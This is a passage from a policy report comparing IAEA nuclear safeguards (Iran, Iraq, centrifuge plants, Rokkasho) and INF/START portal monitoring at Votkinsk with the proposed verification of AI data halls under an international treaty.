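A second system adds the most when its failures are independent of the first's. If each would miss one intrusion in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. But two systems that share a power supply can fail together, so the second adds much less. Designers of a sealed hall should take the precedent seriously, because a verifier could never go back and measure last month's computation.

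Those failure rates are only illustrative, since real ones are hard to find even in the nuclear field. Richter explains that inspectors can calculate the probability of detecting a diversion only where they regularly take quantitative measurements of the material. So nuclear experience does not provide the detection probability missing from the data hall designs, which exist only on paper.

### The size of the system

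The often-quoted figures of 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for the IAEA match those Fournier gave in 2016, so they are about a decade old. Several IAEA publications give newer counts.

| Item | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities | 1,376 | 2023 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | 2023 |
| Facilities monitored by remote transmission | 165 | 2023 |
| Verification activities in the field | more than 3,150 | 2024 |
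| Inspectors regularly deployed to sites | about 275 | 2022 |

The number of cameras has barely changed. The seal figures aren't directly comparable, because Fournier counted seals in place, while the IAEA's 2023 figures cover seals that inspectors verified during the year. The IAEA had about 275 inspectors, according to its 2022 account of their work, and more than 1,380 facilities and other locations to visit in 2024, or about five for each inspector.

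The system is cheap because most of those places need little attention, and a sealed cask does not need a guard. In 2023, the IAEA's safeguards department had a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in extra contributions. That is about €140,000 for each facility or location, less than it would cost to keep two guards at one door around the clock in a rich country, and it also has to cover laboratories and headquarters staff.

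### How far to trust a seal

The IAEA's digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors very rarely fail. The agency reported availability above 99.9 percent for them in the year to June 2025, which by its definition means fewer than one failure for every thousand times it used the systems. This figure doesn't measure whether the devices would have caught a skilled intruder.

Security testers have defeated many kinds of tamper-indicating seal. The IAEA puts its own equipment through vulnerability reviews before relying on it. Even so, inspectors assume that any single seal might fail and make sure a cheater would have to defeat more than one device. Fournier mentions that inspectors typically use COBRA seals together with metal caps, and a camera may be watching both.

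Random checks add to a cheater's risk of being caught. Suppose a store has 200 sealed casks and an inspector picks 20 of them for close examination. If a cheater has tampered with one cask, the inspector has a 10 percent chance of picking it. If the cheater has to tamper with ten casks to get enough material, the chance that the inspector picks at least one of them rises to 66 percent. The inspector still has to recognize the tampering, but the cheater can't know in advance which seals will be examined closely.

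By the same arithmetic, someone who had to bring in many chips would run a higher risk of being caught, but a thief who can copy a model from one server faces only the 10 percent risk.

The timing of visits can be unpredictable too. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider rights, inspectors can usually obtain access on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. Two hours is too short to hide a reprocessing plant but long enough to shut down a computing job and erase the files, so surprise visits to a data hall would work better against hidden hardware than against hidden software.

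### What happened when Iran's record broke

The IAEA's record of Iran's nuclear program became incomplete in stages, beginning long before the bombing of 2025. Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran accepted much closer monitoring than the treaty requires, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, it stopped giving the IAEA access to the workshops and the recordings, although the cameras kept running. In June 2022, after the agency's governing board censured it, Iran had 27 of the cameras removed. The IAEA later told the board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

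Keeping a data hall's footage in the building, as has been suggested, risks repeating what happened in Iran, where the state held the recordings and decided whether inspectors ever saw them. A rule that counts missing footage as a violation would at least discourage withholding it, but would not recover the evidence.

Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear material until June 2025. On June 12, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law.

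Inspectors returned in the autumn and visited many of the sites the bombing had spared, the IAEA's director general told the board in November 2025. They did not get into the damaged ones. A new agreement on procedures, signed in Cairo in September, lasted until November 20, when Iran declared it void. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and verification stopped. During the next three months, inspectors reached only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

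The most important missing material is uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. That is more than ten times the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. The agency normally aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. By June 2026, it had been unable to check this stock for nearly a year, and said its "loss of continuity of knowledge" needed to be addressed with "the utmost urgency".

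Satellite images filled little of the gap. Analysts saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA told member states that it did not know exactly where Iran's newly declared enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

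A gap in the inspection record does not prove cheating. The uranium may lie under rubble, and Iran argued in February 2026 that normal inspections were impracticable under the threat of further attack and inconsistent with its security. But without access to the sites, the IAEA can't confirm that nobody has diverted the material. In an older case, North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, and outsiders now have to rely on satellite images, traces of radioactive gas in the air, and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*.

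The uranium record may still be repairable. If Iran opens the sites, inspectors can weigh what they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms. The centrifuges are a worse problem because nobody outside Iran saw how many it made after February 2021. A data hall left unmonitored for a year would combine the two cases. The verifier could count the accelerators on returning, but could not determine what they had computed or who had copied the weights.

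### Iraq and the buildings next door

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

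Safeguards at the time concentrated on whether declared material stayed in declared places. Iraq built its secret program elsewhere, where there were no seals or cameras, so the equipment had not failed. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit places that states have not declared. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought an Additional Protocol into force.

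In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used these wider rights to visit three undeclared locations in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. The IAEA has said that until Iran applies it again, the agency can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

A treaty on AI would need a similar right of access, first at the sites it already covers. A campus may have several data halls, and inspectors who seal one learn nothing about another that shares its substation and fiber ducts. Past use would also be harder to prove than in the nuclear case. Uranium work leaves particles that a laboratory can detect years later, but a room that once held AI accelerators would probably have nothing comparable after a good cleaning. A hidden hall can be detected while it is running, because it needs a lot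 of power and has to get rid of the heat.

### A cask is easier to watch than a data hall

Spent fuel is unusually easy for inspectors to monitor. It stays where the operator puts it, often for decades, and moving it requires heavy equipment. It also emits radiation, so detectors can confirm what the cameras show. An AI accelerator has no distinctive emissions when it is switched off, and in a crate it looks much like other electronics.

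Heat could help inspectors detect running accelerators, as radiation helps them detect nuclear fuel. Fournier describes a monitor for research reactors that measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculates the reactor's power. If the result is higher than the operator declared, inspectors investigate, because the reactor may have been producing plutonium. A similar instrument on a data hall's cooling circuit could reveal undeclared hardware. At the roughly 2.1 kilowatts per GPU planned for the Batam campus, 500 undeclared chips would use about one megawatt, which would stand out in a 10-megawatt hall but would be only about 0.3 percent of the whole 360-megawatt campus's power. An operator could hide an increase that small by turning off some of the declared chips.

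The largest difference is that people open a data hall every day. Some nuclear facilities are busy too, including enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, and reactors that are refueled several times a day. At these sites, the IAEA has to add instruments that track the material as it moves.

Inspectors could make a hall more like a store by treating each server as a cask and sealing it individually. The door could then open as often as necessary, and inspectors would concentrate on the few servers that technicians had opened since the last visit. But with four GPUs to a server, the Batam campus would have about 42,500 servers, and sealing them all would take far more seals than the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Electronic seals that report remotely would make that more manageable and give the verifier a list of repairs to check. Somebody would still have to look inside each repaired server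 and confirm that the parts installed were the declared ones.

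## Nuclear plants that keep running behind the boundary

Inspectors cannot seal a plant that processes uranium or plutonium around the clock. Two kinds of nuclear plant most resemble a working data hall. At a centrifuge enrichment plant, the owner wants to keep outsiders away from the machines. At a large reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from spent fuel, so much material moves through the pipes that even good measurements could miss enough plutonium for a bomb. At both, inspectors needed more than measurements of what went in and came out.

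### How an enrichment plant's books can balance

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while most power reactors need a few percent. An enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so pipes join many of them into a cascade. Cylinders of natural uranium go in, and cylinders of enriched product and depleted waste, called tails, come out.

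Operators connect the cylinders at stations outside the cascade hall, so an inspector can weigh and sample every declared cylinder without seeing a centrifuge. This can detect an operator skimming uranium from the declared flow. But if the operator brings in an unrecorded cylinder, runs its contents through the cascades and removes the output, the declared feed, product and tails still balance, so these measurements don't reveal it.

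One extra cylinder could be enough. Fehlau and Chambers (1981), in *Perimeter Safeguards Techniques for Uranium Enrichment Plants*, show measurements of a cylinder that held 2,097 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.675 percent. About 1,420 kilograms of that was uranium. If an operator enriched it further, the mass of uranium in the product would be

P = F × (f − t) / (p − t),

where F is the mass of uranium fed in, and f, p and t are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails. With product at 90 percent and tails at the natural 0.71 percent, P is about 47 kilograms. That contains some 42 kilograms of uranium-235, well over the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. It would fit in about five small cylinders of a type that Fehlau and Chambers recorded holding 14.8 kilograms each.

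The operator would also have to rearrange the cascades or misuse their valves, but this might not take long. Hunt warns in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants* that a commercial plant licensed only for low enrichment could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in a short time. Newer cascades are more flexible because their owners want to produce uranium at many enrichment levels efficiently.

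### The attempt to stay outside

Governments first tried to solve this problem at the perimeter. In June 1972, an IAEA working group called for perimeter safeguards because owners would normally keep inspectors out of the cascade area for commercial or security reasons. Fehlau and Chambers describe instruments that Los Alamos had designed by 1975 to detect uranium on people, in vehicles and in packages.

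The doorway monitor for people could run unattended with only a minor loss of sensitivity. Vehicles were harder to monitor because the detectors had to stand farther away and a truck has room for hidden shielding. Matching the doorway monitor's performance would have cost too much, so the team built a loading-dock monitor to detect larger amounts of undeclared feed.

Packages were the hardest to check. The team investigated seven methods, including radiography and neutron beams, and found none entirely satisfactory for an unattended monitor. They either revealed details of centrifuge design or could fail if the package contained shielding. A data hall's loading dock could present the same difficulty, because an image sharp enough to distinguish accelerators from other spare parts might also show how the operator's custom hardware is put together. Someone could open the crates instead, but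 the verifier would then need to have a person at the dock.

At Almelo, in the Netherlands, the dispute was over access to the cascades themselves. In an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, an IAEA safeguards veteran recalls that inspectors wanted to enter the enrichment plant but were told they could not. They could work outside, but from there they could not give assurance that the uranium had not been diverted or enriched further.

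The owners' objection was serious because centrifuge designs are commercial secrets, and a country that obtained them could use them to build its own enrichment plant. An inspector who learned too much could therefore help spread the technology that inspections exist to control. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a model inspection scheme for more than a decade.

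### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

In November 1980, the six countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter. They were Australia, Japan, the United States, and the three partners in a European enrichment venture: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

In an American contribution from April 1981, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and reduced them to ten candidate strategies. Some sent inspectors onto the cascade floor, while others aimed to keep them out almost entirely.

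| Strategy | Estimated entry by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable instruments through the cascade area | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed radiation monitors there | Quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors use both kinds of instrument there | Quarterly |
| Monitors watch from the roof or through ports in the wall | Little or none |
| The operator installs or carries sealed instruments, which inspectors check remotely | Little or none |

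The last two rows would suit an owner best, but inspectors might still have to enter at times to confirm that the assumptions behind the strategy remained true. Gordon and colleagues also rejected a proposal for a plant employee to carry a camera around the building on the inspectors' instructions, because the employee might misrepresent where the camera was. Fixed cameras were more practical, since an inspector could verify their location and field of view. These findings were preliminary, and nobody had yet established how effective any of the ten strategies would be.

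The negotiations were difficult even among friendly governments. Walker, using released American, British and German government documents, found that the three European partners struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. Rivals such as the United States and China would start with much less trust, but they would have only two positions to reconcile.

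After two and a half years, the project chose limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors enter the cascade area a few times a year, on dates the operator can't predict, and there are limits on what they can look at inside. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* presents this as the best solution for commercial plants in countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

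### Two hours' notice and a short list of questions

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the arrangement worked a quarter of a century later. Inspectors typically asked to enter the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities, and they made between 4 and 14 such visits a year. Some countries did not allow visits at night, on weekends or on holidays, so a cheater there could predict some of the hours when inspectors would not come.

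Inside, inspectors could look for unreported equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, and for pipes that joined cascades in series to reach a higher enrichment. They could also measure the enrichment of gas in the main pipes and wipe surfaces to collect particles. The rules also provided for taking gas samples in the hall, but operators seldom allowed it.

Several restrictions protected the owner's secrets. The IAEA did not need to examine the internal details of the centrifuge rotors and bearings, which the machines' casings hid. Operators or national authorities typically barred video cameras from the cascade halls. Inspectors checked for changes in the piping by comparing it with reference photographs, which normally stayed at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. According to the IAEA's guide for designers of enrichment plants, a site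 can also have fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the necessary pipes but not the sensitive equipment.

The project also limited what the instruments revealed. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes the project's choice of a "go/no-go" test, which shows only whether the gas is below 20 percent enrichment. That is all an inspector needs to know to rule out highly enriched uranium. The paper also stresses that the approach should apply equally to all holders of the technology, so no owner would have to reveal more than its competitors.

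These visits were only part of the work. Durst and colleagues describe monthly scheduled inspections or three to six random ones a year, plus an annual stocktaking that could take ten inspectors five working days. The brief entries covered a gap left by all this measurement outside the hall.

The 1983 arrangement has had to change. The IAEA's guide refers to weaknesses in the original model and warns that some plants could make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon faster than the model's designers had assumed. Inspectors have used swipe sampling in cascade halls since 1996. In another addition, the operator files declarations about its cylinders in an electronic "mailbox" and inspectors check them on random visits. This can achieve the same verification with fewer inspection days.

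Relations with owners have changed too. In August 2024, Urenco, which runs the European centrifuge plants, announced a center at its Capenhurst site in England where inspectors can train and engineers can test verification equipment (Urenco, 2024).

### Rokkasho: monitoring as part of the plant

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium. The plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, call it the greatest challenge the IAEA had faced.

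Rokkasho's scale made losses hard to detect by measurement. An older German plant produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year from 30 tonnes of fuel. At that ratio, Rokkasho would produce about 8,000 kilograms a year, and a measurement error of 0.1 percent would be 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved had always known that measurement could not reliably detect a loss of that size. Richter writes that larger flows generally reduce the chance of detection through measurement, so seals, cameras and inspectors' other work matter more.

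The IAEA therefore set out to show that the whole plant was operating as its owner declared. It began work in 1987, and from 1988 to 1992 a forum of more than 50 experts from five countries and two inspectorates advised on the design. The project team numbered about 35 in the final stage. Early involvement mattered because the agency had tried to add monitoring to a finished plant at Tokai, also in Japan, and found it nearly impossible to lay new data lines there. A data hall would be easier to retrofit, since its cable routes are accessible and nothing in it is radioactive.

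Starting early did not prevent expensive mistakes. The operator's contracts made design changes difficult, and at first the IAEA could not say exactly what it needed. During commissioning, the agency found a fault in the tank where operators first measure the dissolved fuel. Protective sleeves around the measuring tubes trapped air bubbles and distorted the pressure readings, so the operator had to cut the sleeves away at great cost.

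The finished system had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. In the area that receives spent fuel, 12 cameras covered the storage ponds and six underwater cameras showed whether transport casks left empty. Pairs of radiation detectors in the unloading canals could register whether fuel was going in or out. Elsewhere, instruments tracked the flow of material with no inspector present. Inspectors could also make short-notice visits and take random samples.

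Inspectors from the IAEA and Japan share a laboratory at the plant, so they don't have to ship every sample to Austria. According to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, the two sides analyze their samples and draw conclusions independently. An automated system tracks the sample bottles and confirms that each sample came from the right tank. The shared laboratory is a useful precedent for the isolated checking room that Cankaya wants inside a data center, although a plutonium sample reveals much less about its owner than a set of model weights does.

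### The price in people and equipment

Ehinger and Johnson describe the instruments as a "large financial burden" and a heavy demand on staff. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, shared the funding. Some measures were more expensive and technically demanding than the expert forum had expected.

Sharing equipment was meant to save money, but making the shared data trustworthy raised the cost significantly. Each party had to be sure that the others could not falsify the readings, and most of the installed systems had few features for proving that their data was genuine, so these had to be added later. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the inspectors, the state and the operator should each have their own instruments wherever possible. The IAEA still plans to share many instruments at a fuel plant under construction on the same site, according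 to Chew, Emmer and colleagues, so a lack of space or money may outweigh that advice. Data hall designers who hope to reuse the operator's power meters and door logs should expect to lose some of the savings.

The Tokai plant gives a rough idea of the staff needed when inspection is less automated. It could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, an eighth of Rokkasho's capacity. Whenever it was running, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three daily shifts and sent more for the monthly stocktaking. A data hall runs all year, so the same coverage would take 1,095 shifts, or about five full-time inspectors per hall.

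Unattended instruments reduce the need for people on site, but someone has to review what they record. Even with improved software, reviewing Rokkasho's camera footage took so long that Ehinger and Johnson recommend using fewer cameras in future. They also consider well-trained inspectors inside the plant more valuable than any of the equipment.

Rokkasho is better evidence about installing such a system than about operating it at full commercial scale. Ehinger and Johnson wrote of its "anticipated success", and APLN's *Rokkasho Redux* recounts how Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited has since repeatedly postponed the plant's completion.

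### Surprise visits to a data hall

Limited-frequency access would suit Scher and Thiergart's rule against fast links between pods, since joining pods resembles joining cascades in series. An inspector could walk a fixed route, compare the cabling with photographs kept under joint seal, and determine whether any fast cable connects two pods. The inspector would not need to see a screen or open a server. This would work only if the cabling itself limited the speed. If an operator could join the pods by changing the settings on a network switch, the inspector would not see the change.

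The example of Rokkasho suggests that neither the operator nor the state should normally see the inspectors' measurements until the operator has filed its own declaration, because otherwise the operator could adjust the declaration to match. A data hall operator could likewise commit to its record of repairs and jobs before learning what the verifier's power meters showed. Comparing readings from several instruments also makes lying harder. At the old German reprocessing plant, inspectors copied readings from paper charts for 25 tanks, and a cheater would have had to falsify many of them consistently.

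Visits are much weaker evidence about past computation. If inspectors make *n* visits a year on independent random days, and forbidden work lasts *d* days, the chance that at least one visit falls while the work is going on is

1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*n*.

With 14 visits a year, the top of the range that Durst and colleagues give, the chance that at least one visit falls during the work is about 70 percent if the work lasts 30 days and 24 percent if it lasts a week. With four visits a year, those chances fall to 29 and 7 percent. A 90 percent chance of arriving during a week-long job would take about 119 visits a year, or one every three days.

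These figures understate a cheater's risk of being caught at an enrichment plant, because altered pipes or uranium particles may remain after the work ends. They overstate the risk at a data hall, where a computation may leave no trace and the operator could stop it during the two hours' notice. The verifier would need instruments that record continuously, and could use the surprise visits to check that they are still connected to the right cables.

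## The treaty record: watching factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

For 21 years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Russia and checked what came out of it, with no right to go inside. The arrangement began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers (US State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The inspections at the factory gate are the best evidence of how portal monitoring works between rivals, and Scher and Thiergart cite their continuation under START as a precedent for data centers.

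### Two plants and 30 inspectors each

The plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, a mobile missile that the treaty banned. It was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, explains that the Americans worried an SS-20 might leave the plant in an SS-25 canister, because the two missiles had similar first stages (the rocket section that fires first) and traveled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages also differed in length, at 2.87 meters for the SS-20 and 3.07 meters for the SS-25.

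The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter. American negotiators had pressed particularly hard for this, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Because the arrangement was reciprocal, Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. It was the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

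The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on July 2, 1988, and began patrolling its 4.7-kilometer perimeter that day. In the early weeks, a duty officer and three inspectors covered each shift, and everyone worked in pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Hughes Technical Services, an American contractor, supplied up to 23 of the 30 people on the permanent team under a $1.8 million contract, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. They included engineers, linguists, chefs and medical staff, and everyone had to take turns at the gate. A nurse who arrived in 1991 wrote that each inspector worked several 12-hour shifts a week, day or night.

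The Magna plant covered 185 acres inside a new nine-foot double fence, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. A housing complex for the 30 Soviet inspectors cost $1.6 million, according to the official history cited by the Federation of American Scientists. The host country built the inspectors' housing, and the inspecting country paid for it. The $1.6 million does not include the military staff, cargo flights or monitoring equipment, so the whole operation cost considerably more.

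The host countries tightly restricted the inspectors' movements. At Votkinsk, 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead to leave, and were always escorted when they did. A data hall operator worried about spies could offer a foreign verifier similar terms. The Votkinsk inspectors could do their whole job from outside the fence, whereas inspectors at a centrifuge plant have to enter the cascade hall.

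### What happened at the gate

Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, each plant could have one main portal and at most two other exits. Anything large enough to be or contain a banned missile had to use the portal, and sensors watched the other exits. Votkinsk had one road and one railway line, both through the portal, and no other exit. Magna had one portal road and two other exits. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

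The host had to declare any large, heavy shipment before it reached the portal and state whether it contained a missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, it left without further checks. If it was big enough but declared to carry no missile, inspectors could look inside, and the host, which knew the contents, had to prove that any large container did not hold a banned missile.

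If the host declared a missile, the inspectors could measure its canister and X-ray the contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile without removing it. The host could not know in advance which canisters they would choose. Both sides certified the measurements, which went into a monthly report that each government kept.

The procedure became simpler with use. In December 1989, the two governments signed a supplement, the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. It dropped the weighing of vehicles at both plants, although either side could bring it back on six months' notice. At Votkinsk, inspectors would look inside every railcar at least 14 meters long and every truck with a cargo section of at least that length. At Magna, they would open any vehicle that could hold cargo at least 3.25 meters long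 and 1.02 meters in diameter. Inspectors could apply either rule with just a tape measure and a fixed rod.

The memorandum also limited the patrols. Inspectors had to announce them and could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved, or tried to move, objects over or through it. These limits were reasonable because a missile as long as a bus could not be passed over a fence by hand.

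### The X-ray machine and the missile that left without a scan

The Americans considered X-ray imaging essential because it could show the length of a second stage inside a closed canister. Their machine, CargoScan, stood in a building beside the track, and a cable pulled each railcar through it. CargoScan was the last part of the system to arrive. In June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents and finish the buildings, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready.

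The Soviet side did not agree that the X-ray system was ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and storing the images on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they also worried about the effect of X-rays on solid rocket fuel and about what design details the images might reveal.

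On March 1, a railcar came out carrying a missile. Inspectors measured the missile by hand and asked to scan it, but Soviet officials refused to move it to CargoScan. Both sides agreed to put it in a heated inspection building, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments argued. The plant owed its customer, the Defense Ministry, fines for late delivery. The Soviet side told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half-jokingly, whether they would help pay.

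On the evening of March 9, the plant announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander declared that his government had been denied its treaty right to an image. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Lifflander and his colleagues shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, the number an SS-25 should have. The railcar left without a scan. Despite American objections, two more missile cars left that day after inspectors checked them by hand.

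The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both countries sent experts to Votkinsk. In five days, they agreed on changes to CargoScan that met the Soviet concerns without weakening its treaty functions. The system was operating by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lifflander says Washington classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

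The dispute could have gone much worse if the X-ray machine had been the inspectors' only tool. They could also measure the canister and have it opened, so they still had good evidence about the missile in the first railcar when diplomacy failed. For the next two missiles, they had only external measurements. A data hall agreement would need similar fallbacks, with a rule for what happens if a scanner is broken or its use is in dispute. Under the 1989 memorandum's rule for short-notice inspections at other missile sites, the host did not have to open a container to prove it was complying if the inspectors' own equipment failed through no fault of the host.

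Goodwill also mattered. In March 1990, both governments wanted the treaty to survive. If either had been looking for a reason to leave, the same railcar could have ended the agreement. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf 2019), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reviews three other disputes between Washington and Moscow, some earlier and some later, and concludes that success often depends more on politics than on technical evidence.

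### The same gate under START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles, so inspectors at the gate had to count permitted missiles as well as look for forbidden ones. Monitoring under START began at Votkinsk in January 1995 and ran alongside the INF inspections until their 13-year term ended in May 2001.

The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* sets out the START rules. The host had to declare any object large enough to contain a relevant missile at least 30 minutes before the object reached the portal. It had to state the type of each declared missile in writing, and no canister could hold more than one missile. Inspectors could read and record the unique identifier on each missile for a mobile launcher. If the host said that a vehicle or container held no missile, it had to prove this by letting inspectors measure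 the space, look inside or use another listed method. The host could choose the method, which let it protect secrets.

START no longer let inspectors X-ray missiles, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the American team. Imaging remained only as one way for a host to show that a container had no missile in it. The other equipment listed in the US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* was fairly basic, including infrared and magnetic sensors, gates, floodlights and measuring rods.

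Even a gate with one railway line produced awkward cases. Railcars sometimes had to leave through the portal just to turn around, which technically made them exports. The parties eventually agreed that two monitors could accompany such a car throughout the maneuver, provided nobody removed any cargo. A data hall will have similar cases, such as a truck that arrives with the wrong pallet and has to take it back unopened.

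### Why the inspectors left

The American inspectors left Votkinsk on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. To explain the departure, Obama administration officials told Congress that they were "stuck" with a deal the Bush administration had made, according to The Washington Times (2009). Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification under Bush, replied that she had sent Russia only a proposal. She said it left out Votkinsk because the Bush team did not plan to limit missiles and so did not need to count them. Obama's negotiators did want to limit missiles, and she thought it would have made sense for them to keep the inspectors there.

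Russia's position was clearer. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) cites a source close to the talks who said that Moscow insisted on leaving factory monitoring out of the next treaty. AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009) cites press reports and experts who said that Washington had asked for an extension and Moscow had refused. The reported request is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Obama team had no choice, although the team may have asked late and with little hope of success.

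The arrangement had also become lopsided. Russian inspectors had left Magna in 2001, and in the same year Russia lost its right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, because the United States had stopped making the missile assembled there. For the arrangement's last eight years, Russia had American inspectors at its factory gate but no equivalent post in the United States, which probably made the inspectors' presence harder to defend in Moscow. A treaty on data halls could run into the same trouble if one country stopped building them or moved its computing elsewhere.

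The next treaty, New START, did not restore the permanent watch at Votkinsk. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists the monitoring of mobile missiles among the main differences between the two treaties.

### Why missiles suited this method

A missile is too long and heavy for a worker to carry out, and moving one requires a special railcar and suitable track. Inspectors could ignore nearly everything that left Votkinsk because it was too short to contain a missile. Russia built only dozens of long-range missiles during the 15 years of START monitoring, so the inspectors could look closely at each one.

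A missile also has to leave the factory to be useful. The inspectors could not have known whether the plant was assembling SS-20s and storing them in a shed, but those missiles would have been no threat until they reached the army. An undeclared accelerator is most useful inside the hall, so inspectors there would have to watch the entrances as closely as the Votkinsk inspectors watched the exits.

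The treaty could also work despite small failures. Podvig and Woolf quote Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, who told the Senate in 1988 that he had high, though not perfect, confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force undetected. One smuggled SS-20 would not have changed the balance of power. By the same standard, a few smuggled accelerators would not matter much, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping hundreds or thousands. Model weights need a stricter standard, because a single stolen copy gives the thief the whole model.

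Inspectors who rely on a size threshold also miss anything smaller. The INF Treaty banned both ground-launched cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, but its gate rules were designed for the ballistic ones, which are much larger. In the 2010s, long after INF monitoring had ended, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. Even if inspectors had still been at Votkinsk, they could have found the missile only if Russia had sent it through their gate in a vehicle long enough that they were allowed to open it.

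### What comes into a data hall

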